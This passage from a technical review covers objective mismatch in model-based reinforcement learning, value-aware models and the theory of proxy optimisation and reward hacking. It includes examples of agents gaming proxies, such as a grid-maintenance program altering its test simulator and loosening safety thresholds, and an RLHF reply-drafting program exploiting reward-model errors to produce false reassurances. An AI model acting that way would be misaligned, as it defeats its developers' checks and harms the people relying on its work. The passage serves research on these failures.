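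There is a theoretical case for doing this. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote a bound on how wrong a model can be about the total reward a policy will earn. The error is at most

√2 × *γR*√*ε* / (1 − *γ*)²

plus a term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. Here *ε* limits the average KL divergence between the true next-state probabilities and the model's, *R* is the largest possible reward per step, and *γ* is the discount factor, the amount by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. If the model is perfect, *ε* is zero and this part of the error vanishes.

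The bound guarantees much less when the model is imperfect. With *γ* = 0.99 and *R* = 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. To guarantee an error below 1, even without the extra term, *ε* would have to be below about five billionths. The bound describes the worst case, and agents often plan well with far less accurate models. But it doesn't show which of two moderately accurate models will lead to better plans, because that depends on where the models make their errors.

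Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and tested it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. They compared likelihood with reward across 1,000 models for the cart and 2,400 for the cheetah. On data from expert runs, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. On data covering the whole range of states, the two had no clear relationship.

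They also searched deliberately for a model that predicts well but controls badly. Starting from a cart model that earned a reward of 176, where the maximum is about 180, they adjusted only its last layer, roughly 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. In the example they plot, the planned controls hardly changed except at one moment, when a small difference spoiled the result. Because the search was deliberate, the experiment shows that such models exist near good ones but not how often ordinary training produces them.

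Lambert and colleagues' remedy was to give more weight to prediction errors near the best path through the task. This helped when data were scarce, but training too close to the best path made performance worse, because the agent sometimes strayed into states it modeled poorly. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance. Weighting each state by its immediate reward would avoid this, but they expected it to neglect the steps that lead to the reward.

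### Distinctions a planner can ignore

A more general approach, value-aware learning, weights the model's errors by their effect on predicted value. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there under a given policy. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Modhe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) explains that value-aware training, unlike likelihood training, doesn't penalise a model for predicting the wrong one of two possible next states if both have the same value.

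Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. Planning algorithms repeatedly update their estimate of a state's value by adding the expected immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state:

*T*v(*s*) = E[*r* + *γ*v(*s*′)]

The expectation is over the policy's actions and the next states *s*′ that the model predicts. Two models are value equivalent if they produce the same update for every policy and value function in a given set. A planner that uses only those policies and functions behaves the same with either model.

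Suppose a delivery robot can enter a corridor that leads to an east lobby, a west lobby or a dead end. Reaching either lobby gives a reward of 10 and reaching the dead end gives 0, with no other rewards and no discounting. Engineers can choose between two imperfect models of the corridor.

| | East lobby | West lobby | Dead end | Predicted value | KL divergence, truth to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
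| Truth | 45% | 45% | 10% | 9 | 0 |
| Lopsided model | 80% | 10% | 10% | 9 | 0.42 |
| Balanced model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 8 | 0.04 |

Likelihood training would choose the balanced model, which is much closer to the true probabilities. Suppose the robot could also take the stairs, which are certain to yield 8.5. With the balanced model, it takes the stairs and loses 0.5 on average compared with the corridor. With the lopsided model, it takes the corridor. The lopsided model gives the wrong probabilities for which lobby the robot will reach, but the difference between the lobbies doesn't matter for this decision. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that maximum likelihood can pick a model that isn't value equivalent even when an equivalent one is available.

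They also show that a model has to keep more distinctions as the set of policies and functions grows. Once the set includes every policy and function, only the true model qualifies. In their experiments, models trained for value equivalence did better than models trained to maximize likelihood, most clearly when the models had little capacity. They suggest the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi with a model trained to predict values and moves.

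Bisimulation metrics, which Ferns, Panangaden and Precup developed for decision problems with finitely many states, apply a related idea to pairs of states. One common form sets the distance between states *s* and *t* to

*d*(*s*, *t*) = max over actions *a* of [ |*r*(*s*, *a*) − *r*(*t*, *a*)| + *γW*(*s*, *t*, *a*) ]

Here *W* is the smallest average distance, measured by *d*, that probability must move to turn one state's next-state distribution into the other's. Although *d* is defined in terms of itself, the definition has exactly one solution when *γ* is below 1.

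If the two lobbies offer the same rewards and lead to the same places, their distance is zero and a planner can treat them as one state. If every action in the west lobby earns 0.1 less reward, the distance is 0.1. If that difference comes one step later and *γ* is 0.9, the distance is 0.09. The best achievable values of two states never differ by more than their distance, so merging states with a small distance between them does limited harm.

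A bisimulation metric can assign a nonzero distance to two states that have the same value. With *γ* = 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 9 now and one that gives a reward of 10 a step later have the same value, but the metric separates them because their immediate rewards differ. It therefore drops fewer distinctions than value equivalence does for a single value function.

### Difficulties in practice

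Value-aware training needs a value function, but agents usually learn a model because they don't yet know the values. They must therefore use their current estimates, which are poor at first, and the values they estimate from the model change whenever the model does. Modhe and colleagues found that algorithms often updated the model many times using an out-of-date value estimate. Updating the estimate more often helped, and in one algorithm value-aware training then outperformed likelihood-based training on most tasks. In another algorithm, it roughly matched likelihood-based training on several tasks but earned very little reward on the simulated ant and half-cheetah.

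The loss itself can also be wrong. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MuZero's loss and several related ones can favour an incorrect model when the model makes random predictions. This happens because the loss compares one outcome drawn from the model with one from the world, which adds the model's own variability to its measured error.

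For example, suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. A perfect model also predicts 0 or 10 at random, so it is off by 10 half the time and its average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts 4 has an average squared error of (16 + 36)/2 = 26. The loss is therefore lower for a model with the wrong average than for one that is exactly right. Voelcker and colleagues' correction subtracts the variance of the model's predictions, which is 25 for the perfect model and 0 for the other. The corrected losses are 25 and 26, so the perfect model now has the lower loss.

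This correction repairs the model's training, but MuZero's loss also trains the value estimates, and the bias there can't be fixed as simply. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training those estimates with a standard loss instead. They also prove that a model without randomness can be enough to predict values correctly one step ahead, which helps explain why such models have worked well. However, models with randomness still did better in some of their tests.

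Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that try to resolve objective mismatch. Several of the results they describe fit the principle that weights matter most when ability is limited. One value-aware method reached solutions similar to those of likelihood training when the model was a large neural network, but did better when the network had fewer layers or the state included irrelevant variables. Another method, which trains the model directly for its effect on decisions, also had an advantage under similar restrictions. But a third method handled irrelevant variables well in a simple control problem and did no better than likelihood training in more complex simulations.

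### Recent tests of prediction error

Many researchers still use prediction error to choose between models, but *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) suggests that this remains unreliable. Cheung and He studied a model that predicts a compact encoding of the next camera image. They continued training it on a task in which the agent pushes a block into position, and tested its planning after each pass through the data. The first pass reduced one-step error by 32% and raised the success rate from 90% to 94.4%. The next four reduced error by another 11%, but success stayed between 93.6% and 94.7%. Across the 15 versions saved after these passes (five from each of three training runs), the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

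A success rate above 90% leaves little room to improve, so Cheung and He looked separately at trials that began where training data were sparse. Success there started at 80%, rose to 89% after the first pass and then stopped improving. In a different task, error fell by 93% while success fell by 0.7 percentage points. But each test had only 50 trials, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about four to seven points, so later passes may have helped slightly.

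*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports that, of three models, the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst at reaching distant goals, possibly because a more accurate model makes the planner commit to more extreme actions. But the models also differed in how many past observations they used, and three models are too few to separate the two explanations. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) describes how such a failure could arise within a single decision. When the goal was a state the system had already reached, the model sometimes predicted that a slightly different action would match the goal more closely than the action that had led there. Taking the different action then left the system farther from the goal.

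*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) uses a controlled experiment to test how much it matters which parts of the state a model predicts badly. An agent in a small grid has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers that describe its state affect the task, and the other six, such as a colour and the position of a wandering object, don't. Two models had total prediction errors within 1% of each other, but the one with most of its error in the irrelevant numbers succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 37% for the one with errors in the relevant numbers. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error in the relevant numbers.

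These correlations probably overstate how well the approach would work elsewhere. The planner read only the relevant numbers, so errors in the others couldn't affect it, and 48 of the 55 models were artificial, with noise added where Wang and colleagues chose. Among the seven learned models, neither kind of error reliably predicted how the models ranked in performance. One model, which left out the irrelevant numbers, had the lowest error on the relevant ones but succeeded only 4% of the time, because its simulated futures drifted away from anything in its training data.

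Another learned model failed because of a single rare event, picking up the key. Its training data came from random actions and contained few examples of this. Its average errors were small, but it never learned that the agent would be carrying the key afterwards. It therefore always predicted that the door would stay shut, and the agent never reached the goal.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that a model accurate everywhere is sufficient for planning, but is neither necessary nor achievable with finite capacity. Developers therefore have to decide what a model may get wrong, and that depends on the task. Wang and colleagues changed their task so that the colour, previously irrelevant, showed which of two goals was safe. The success rate of a model with noise in the colour fell from 97% on the original task to 82% on the new one.

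### When the values come from a proxy

This dependence on the task suggests that when the reward function is itself a proxy, value-aware learning may produce a model that predicts the proxy's values but drops the distinctions that would show the proxy to be wrong. This is an inference from the results above, and none of these studies tested it.

Suppose the delivery robot's reward function counts only parcels, and people later discover that the robot blocks a fire exit whenever it passes through the west lobby. The lopsided model is exactly right about the proxy's value, but it predicts a blocked exit 10% of the time when the true figure is 45%. Anyone who used it to check the robot's plans would greatly underestimate the danger.

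Correcting the reward function wouldn't be enough either. If it subtracts 4 points for a blocked exit, the west lobby is worth 6, and the true value of the corridor falls to 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 6 = 7.2. The robot should then take the stairs, which are still worth 8.5. But the lopsided model values the corridor at 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.6, so the robot keeps using it. With the balanced model, which likelihood training would have chosen, the corridor's value is 6.4 and the robot takes the stairs.

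This problem is more serious the more strictly developers train for value alone. Many systems combine several objectives. TD-MPC, for example, which Wei and colleagues describe as very successful across 104 control tasks, also learns to predict rewards and its own future encodings of what it observes, and this may preserve some of the detail that values leave out. Developers could also keep the original observations and train a separate model on them to check plans, though this would take more computing power. A third option, within the framework of Grimm and colleagues, is to add functions for other things people might care about, such as whether the robot enters the west lobby. The lopsided model would then no longer count as equivalent to the truth, but someone would have to think of adding that function before anyone knew about the fire exit.

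## What happens to the things a proxy leaves out?

The delivery robot blocked a fire exit because its reward function gave blocked exits no weight. The robot gained nothing from the blocked exit itself, but optimisation tends to use up the things a proxy ignores, because they often take up time, money or space that an agent could use for things the proxy counts.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this idea into a model and worked out when the harm has no limit.

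### A shared budget

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about, and each feature has a lower bound. The true objective rises with every feature. Every feature also uses resources, and the total used in any state can't exceed a fixed limit. The agent has a subset proxy, which rises with some of the features and doesn't depend on the others. The agent changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can be.

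At the proxy's optimum, every ignored feature is at its lower bound. If one were above it, the agent could lower that feature slightly, which would leave the proxy unchanged and free part of the budget. The agent could then raise the proxy by using the freed budget on a feature the proxy counts, so the original state wasn't optimal. The agent doesn't need to know that the ignored features exist, and it will give up any amount of them for the smallest gain in the features the proxy counts.

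Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The squares of these four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and quality are easier to measure, so the proxy counts only those two. Suppose both start at 1, while diversity and wellbeing start at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and quality, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and anyone who stopped watching there would conclude that the proxy works. The total then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and quality at 7.1 each and the other two at zero.

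### Happiness and beauty

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth uses a smaller example with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and the budget constraint is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, so each additional unit of either uses twice as much of the budget as the last. The true objective is *x* + *y*. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone.

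In the best state, 2^*x* = 2^*y* = 10, so *x* and *y* are each about 3.32 and the true value is 6.64. Suppose the agent starts at (3, 3) and uses the spare budget before it gives up any beauty.

| | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | Budget used | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| After spending the spare budget | 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| After giving up one unit of beauty | 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
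| Proxy's optimum | 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last two units of beauty gains only a quarter of a unit of happiness. The regret at the end is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Neth points out that people should measure beauty and optimise the true objective instead of the proxy if they would lose less than 2.4 by doing so.

If the agent starts at (2, 2) instead, it ends in the same place, but the true value rises from 4 to 4.25. The proxy then does some good, but far less than it could.

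The result also depends on beauty's lower bound. If a rule kept beauty at 2 or more, the proxy's optimum would be (4, 2), which is worth as much as the start at (3, 3). If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would push it there to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the true value would drop to about −5.7.

### When the harm has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a condition called compactness determines whether this kind of loss can grow without limit. The condition holds if, ignoring the lower bounds, the states that fit the budget and are worth at least *u* form a compact set for every level of true value *u*. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any one direction leads to states that are either over budget or worth less than *u*.

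If the condition holds, and an ignored feature can fall far enough, then optimising any subset proxy eventually pushes the true value below any level *u*. The set of states worth at least *u* is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy value in the set. From that state, the agent can give up a little of the ignored feature to gain a little of a counted one, which raises the proxy further. The proxy's optimum must therefore lie outside the set, where the true value is below *u*.

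Compactness tends to hold when each further increase in a feature brings less benefit or uses more of the budget. It fails when a trade stays worthwhile no matter how far the agent takes it. Suppose the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the true objective is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. Each unit of *x* that the agent gives up allows another unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much, so the proxy's optimum is also the best state.

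One reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that published the paper, summarised the theorem as roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad. This fairly summarises why the harm has no limit, but it leaves out the swap, which explains why the agent goes to the bad part.

### Two objections and two replacements

Neth objects that compactness is too weak in one way. It holds in the happiness example wherever the agent starts, so it can't distinguish the harmful case at (3, 3) from the helpful one at (2, 2). The theorem predicts harm only if the lower bounds are low enough, and they might not be.

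He also considers the compactness condition too strong, because it excludes every true objective that has a worst possible value. Suppose we replace *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^−(*x*+*y*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This ranks the states as before, so the proxy still leads from a better state to a worse one. But now all the states that satisfy the resource constraint are worth at least 0. If we ignore the lower bounds, the set of these states extends downwards without end, so it is not compact.

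The second objection doesn't refute the theorem, since unlimited harm is impossible when there is a worst possible value. But it shows that someone who wants to know whether a proxy will make things worse needs a different condition, and Neth proposes two.

Minimal Balance requires that every best possible state has at least one ignored feature above its lower bound. The proxy's optimum has every ignored feature at its lower bound, so it can't be a best state. The happiness example meets Minimal Balance, because the best state has 3.32 units of beauty. The condition fails if happiness takes eight times as many resources, beauty counts double, and the proxy is beauty alone. The best state then has no happiness, and optimizing the proxy leads to it. Minimal Balance concerns only whether the proxy's optimum is a best state, so it also holds when the agent starts from (2, 2), where using the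 proxy is better than doing nothing.

Actual Balance requires that some ignored feature is now above its lower bound, and that every possible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the present one. If both are true, optimising the proxy must end in a worse state than the present one. No state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so the condition correctly holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and correctly fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

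A critic could object that Actual Balance assumes most of what it is meant to prove. Given the swap argument, it amounts to saying that no gain in the counted features could make up for losing the ignored one entirely, and anyone who trusts the proxy can deny that. Still, it raises a question people can often answer. Neth describes a university department that judges its research by the number of papers it publishes. Its members may have no formula for good research, but they can probably say whether publishing more papers could ever make up for those papers having no significance. To answer, they only have to rank the two situations, without putting a number on either.

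### What the swap argument assumes

The argument depends on every ignored feature using up some of the budget, which is often false over part of the feature's range. A hospital that counts only operations still needs rested surgeons, because cutting their sleep below a certain point would reduce the number of operations. Optimising the proxy would preserve some rest, but only as much as the operations require.

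The agent must also be able to change every feature and must keep optimizing until it reaches the optimum. Neth stresses that the results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins. The model has no uncertainty and no rival agents. It also assumes that the proxy is incomplete rather than noisy, which is a separate fault that requires different mathematics.

People can also change the proxy before it does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true value gained for each extra unit of budget spent on it. In the recommendation example, a feature at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and quality and about 0.07 for diversity and wellbeing. A proxy that counts the most sensitive features raises the true value as long as the agent takes small steps and wastes nothing. When all four features reach 5, their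 sensitivities are equal and the agent should stop.

Without the assumption about waste, an agent could destroy a great deal of an ignored feature for a tiny gain in a counted one, and in the worst case the only safe choice is to switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can reach the best state if they keep updating the proxy and the agent holds every ignored feature constant. Methods that penalise side effects are meant to approximate the second condition.

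Neth replies that choosing proxies this way requires measuring every feature and its effect on the true objective, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things get worse, which requires only that people notice the decline. But some effects take years to appear, and a decline may have other causes.

### How rarely two objectives agree

A proxy and a true objective can conflict even without a shared budget. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true objective.

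Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point on the true objective. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, leaving out the kitchen can make a better and a worse choice of rooms score the same, but it never makes the worse one score higher.

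Whether it is safe to give every room the same weight also depends on what the rooms are really worth. If they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each room 1 point never reverses a true preference. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy does reverse one, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, 2 points to 1, even though together they are worth only 2.5.

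These safe cases disappear if the robot can act at random. For example, the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom then ranks two robots in the opposite order from the true objective. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both measures. One that cleans the attic nine times in ten and always cleans the kitchen scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true objective.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include some policy and every slight variation of it, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't avoid this result, because that set also includes a policy and all its slight variations.

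This is because expected reward is a sum, over every state and action, of how often the policy leads there multiplied by the reward. In the space of these frequencies, the expected reward for each reward function rises fastest in one direction. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step goes forwards along one and backwards along the other. Similarly, if one traveller wants to go north and another north-east, a step west-north-west helps the first and sets back the second. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, and rewards that add up over time, with later rewards discounted.

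Skalse and colleagues also prove, however, that when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as the eight sets of rooms the robot might clean, there is always a safe proxy that differs from the true objective and isn't constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in this theorem. The theorem fails, for instance, if there are only two policies, because a proxy that distinguishes between them must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it. The paper also proves a similar impossibility for agents that plan with a learned model. Over a large set of policies, an imperfect model nearly always ranks some pair the wrong way round, even if the reward function is exactly right. Unlike with proxies, a finite list doesn't guarantee that a safe model exists.

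These theorems count every reversed pair, however small the difference and however unlikely an agent is to meet it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that neglects the dishes to solve climate change, which would do badly on a dishwashing proxy and very well by human standards. That makes the proxy hackable, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find such a policy. The researchers call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. For the cleaning robot, a proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is hackable once the robot can act at random, yet the robot gets its highest proxy score by cleaning both rooms, which earns at least 2 of the 3 points that matter.

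*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. Their definition considers only proxies that correlate with the true objective under a reference policy, and counts one as hackable only if optimising it leads to worse results than that policy. It resembles Actual Balance because both compare the end of optimisation with a starting point. It seems more useful to someone deciding whether to optimise a proxy, while the stricter definition matters more to someone who can't predict where optimisation will stop.

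### How much a safe proxy must contain

Designers could try to make a proxy safe by putting more information about the true objective into it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much would be enough for a very capable agent. They study objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a program that maintains a power grid's software. Its proxy rewards few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The program could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds and pass the tests by altering the simulator. This would leave the grid open to a far worse blackout. The designers could forbid both tricks once they noticed them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are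 too many others to list in advance.

They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. The first agent knows nothing about the world or the true objective. A robot with an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The best expected result for such an agent is the contemporary value, *V*₀. The second agent understands the world completely but pursues an objective unrelated to what people want, so it could very effectively rearrange the world into something that nobody values. The best expected result for this agent is the primordial value, which they take to be close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*† set between these two values. The term therefore covers a wide range of results, including anything noticeably worse than the untrained robot's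 result if the threshold is close to *V*₀.

Under certain assumptions, a proxy that avoids catastrophe must carry at least

*D* / *p*

bits of information about the true objective. Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome where this chance is highest and averaged over the environments the agent might face. *D* is the KL divergence from a coin that lands heads with probability *V*† to one that does so with a probability slightly above the primordial value (the gap is half the standard deviation of the result).

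A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and each outcome has a one in 1,000 chance of being attainable. We can picture the outcomes as randomly divided into 1,000 groups, only one of which is attainable. The agent will find out which one, but the designer has to write the proxy beforehand, so each group's highest-scoring outcome has to be safe in most of the groups. Achieving this in 90% of the groups takes at least 5.5 bits per group, or about 5,500 bits in total.

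This is less than a page of text, and even a million groups would require less than a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive numbers by suggesting that one outcome for a coding agent, including all its future inputs and logs, might take terabytes to specify, and that a plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But their formula depends on the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. A terabyte for each means that only about one outcome in 2^(8 trillion) is safe. That isn't absurd, because almost every possible string of data is meaningless noise, but the figure is an illustration rather than a measurement.

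The assumptions are also open to dispute. The main theorem treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which an agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. They argue that the bound would stay large because similar outcomes are about equally attainable, but their calculation assumes that either all or none of the outcomes in a group are attainable. A critic could reply that a capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in a broad group such as "the grid works much as it does today", so *p* would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to *D* alone.

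The theorem also assumes that an agent can learn nothing about what is good from what is attainable. This too is doubtful, since people have already shaped much of the world to suit themselves, and an agent could learn from that. Finally, the theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance, and that the agent knows its environment and maximises the proxy fully. Developers usually train current systems for a limited time and then freeze them, so these systems don't explicitly maximise anything once in use. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems might behave as if they did.

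### Why a less capable agent can do better

The same paper proves that even a very poor proxy can be useful if the agent's capability is limited. The agent starts with a base policy that picks at random among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true objective. It then changes the probabilities to maximise

*λ* × (expected proxy score) − (KL divergence from the base policy)

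where *λ* is the optimisation pressure. The solution is to multiply each policy's original probability by e^(*λ* × its proxy score) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely policies. Of these, 5,000 achieve nothing and score 0 on both the proxy and the true objective. Another 4,999 are helpful, with a true value of 0.5 and a proxy score of 1. The last is a disaster, with a true value of −1, but it scores 2 on the proxy.

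| Optimisation pressure *λ* | Chance of the disaster | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 82% | −0.72 |

Moderate pressure mostly moves the agent from useless policies to helpful ones, because there are thousands of helpful policies and only one disastrous one. Strong pressure selects the disastrous policy. An agent acting at random would almost never find it, which fits the paper's claim that the danger comes from competence rather than incompetence.

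Marklund and colleagues call their result Goldilocks' law. For any limit above zero on the bits of information a proxy may carry, some proxy within that limit and some positive *λ* give a better expected result than *V*₀. The law requires only that there are finitely many policies and outcomes and that the agent's starting policies don't all turn out equally well. To prove it, they build a proxy by adding random noise to a small multiple of the true objective. With this proxy, the expected true value at first rises as *λ* increases from zero, and it rises faster when the starting policies differ more in their true results.

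This guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that a designer's proxy is suitable. The noise in the construction is independent of the true objective, whereas the error in a subset proxy consists of the features it leaves out. A proxy that rewarded only harmful policies would do damage at any level of pressure. The theorem also doesn't determine how large the gain is or how much pressure is too much. In the example, the proxy score rises throughout, so an engineer would have to check the true value to find that a *λ* of 4 is better than 10.

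## Why can a proxy that is accurate on average fail once it is optimised?

A proxy can include every consequence that matters and still score individual outcomes too high or too low. It is accurate on average if these errors cancel out. But optimisation selects outcomes with high scores, and overestimates are more common among those than among outcomes in general. The harm depends on how large the errors can be, where they occur and whether they vary with the true value.

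### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a proxy score is the true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an option scores *m*, its expected true value is *m*/2, because value and error have the same distribution and so contribute equally on average. More generally, the true value's expected share of the score is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of the true value, the share is one fifth.

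Selecting the highest score still helps here, and a wider search finds a better program on average. If the medical practice picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 programs, that program's score averages about 4.6 and its true value about 2.3. With a million programs, the averages are about 6.9 and 3.4. In both cases the true value averages about half the score.

### When some errors are enormous

This changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. In the table below, the true value is always normally distributed, while the error is either normal or heavy-tailed (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, which is shaped like a normal distribution near the middle but has much larger extremes).

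| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, an option that scores 100 is worth less on average than one that scores 2. The chance of a true value above 10 is less than one in 10²³, while the chance of an error above 10 is about one in 1,000. So almost every score above 10 comes from an ordinary option with a large error.

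Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of options that score above *t* approaches the average of all options as *t* grows. They also prove that this expected value grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit. This fits El-Mhamdi and Hoang's finding that the tails of the discrepancy determine whether Goodhart's law takes its weak or strong form.

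Light tails aren't enough if the error depends on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are standard normal. The proxy is exactly right about any option whose true value lies outside the range from −1 to 1, but inside that range it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every true value, so the proxy is unbiased everywhere. To score above 6, an option needs either a true value above 6, which has a chance of about one in a billion, or a middling true value and a large error, which has a chance of about one in 800. The winners are therefore nearly always middling options, and their true value never averages more than about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because within the noisy range a better option is more likely to reach a high score.)

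### Why a KL penalty does not solve the problem

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's choices between outputs, then train the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base policy. They hope that a model that stays close to the base policy will mostly produce outputs the reward model can score accurately.

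Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting KL divergence from the base policy can fail completely if rewards under that policy are heavy-tailed. For any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

Suppose the chance of an output with a reward above *x* is 1/*x*³ when *x* is large. A new policy behaves like the old one, except that it produces an output with a reward above 10,000 once in 1,000 times instead of once in a trillion. This raises the average reward by about 10 or more, while the KL divergence between the two policies is roughly 0.001 × ln(10⁹) − 0.001, or about 0.02. If the new policy instead produces an output with a reward above a million once in 100,000 times, the average still rises by about 10 or more, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence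 of 0.02 could raise the average by no more than 0.2.

In both cases the new policy acts as before at least 99.9% of the time, so the true value hardly changes unless it also has a heavy tail. The penalty fails because it depends on how much the probabilities change, and with a heavy tail, a tiny change in probability is enough to gain a huge reward.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under a simple penalty, both the reward and the KL divergence would keep growing, which might allow the true value to grow too. They are more worried about systems that hold the KL divergence at a fixed level, because the agent can then gain more from making its rare exploits more extreme than from improving its ordinary work. They support this argument with a simplified model but haven't proved it.

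They also looked for heavy tails in two small open reward models. Rewards for 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards and found some, but these were extremely improbable. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the search covered very few of the possible sequences, so later reward models could still have heavy tails.

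Developers can rule out heavy tails by clipping the reward to a fixed range, but this causes a different problem when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if both fall beyond the clipping limit.

### Errors where the training data are thin

A learned reward model also tends to make larger errors where it had little training data, and optimisation can lead the agent there.

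Suppose the medical practice has a program that drafts replies to patients, and one reply in 1,000 reassures the patient about a test that nobody has done. These false reassurances have a true value of −1, and all other replies have a true value of 0. The reward model scores the other replies correctly but gives the false reassurances +1. Its average error on the program's replies is 0.002, so it looks very accurate. But a program that maximises this reward writes only false reassurances. The reward model's average error on those replies is 2, and the program's regret is 1, the largest possible here.

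The error grows a thousandfold because false reassurances become a thousand times more common. In general, we can calculate the average error under a new policy by multiplying each output's error by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then averaging over the old data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds this error using an "amplification factor" that measures how far the new distribution departs from the training data.

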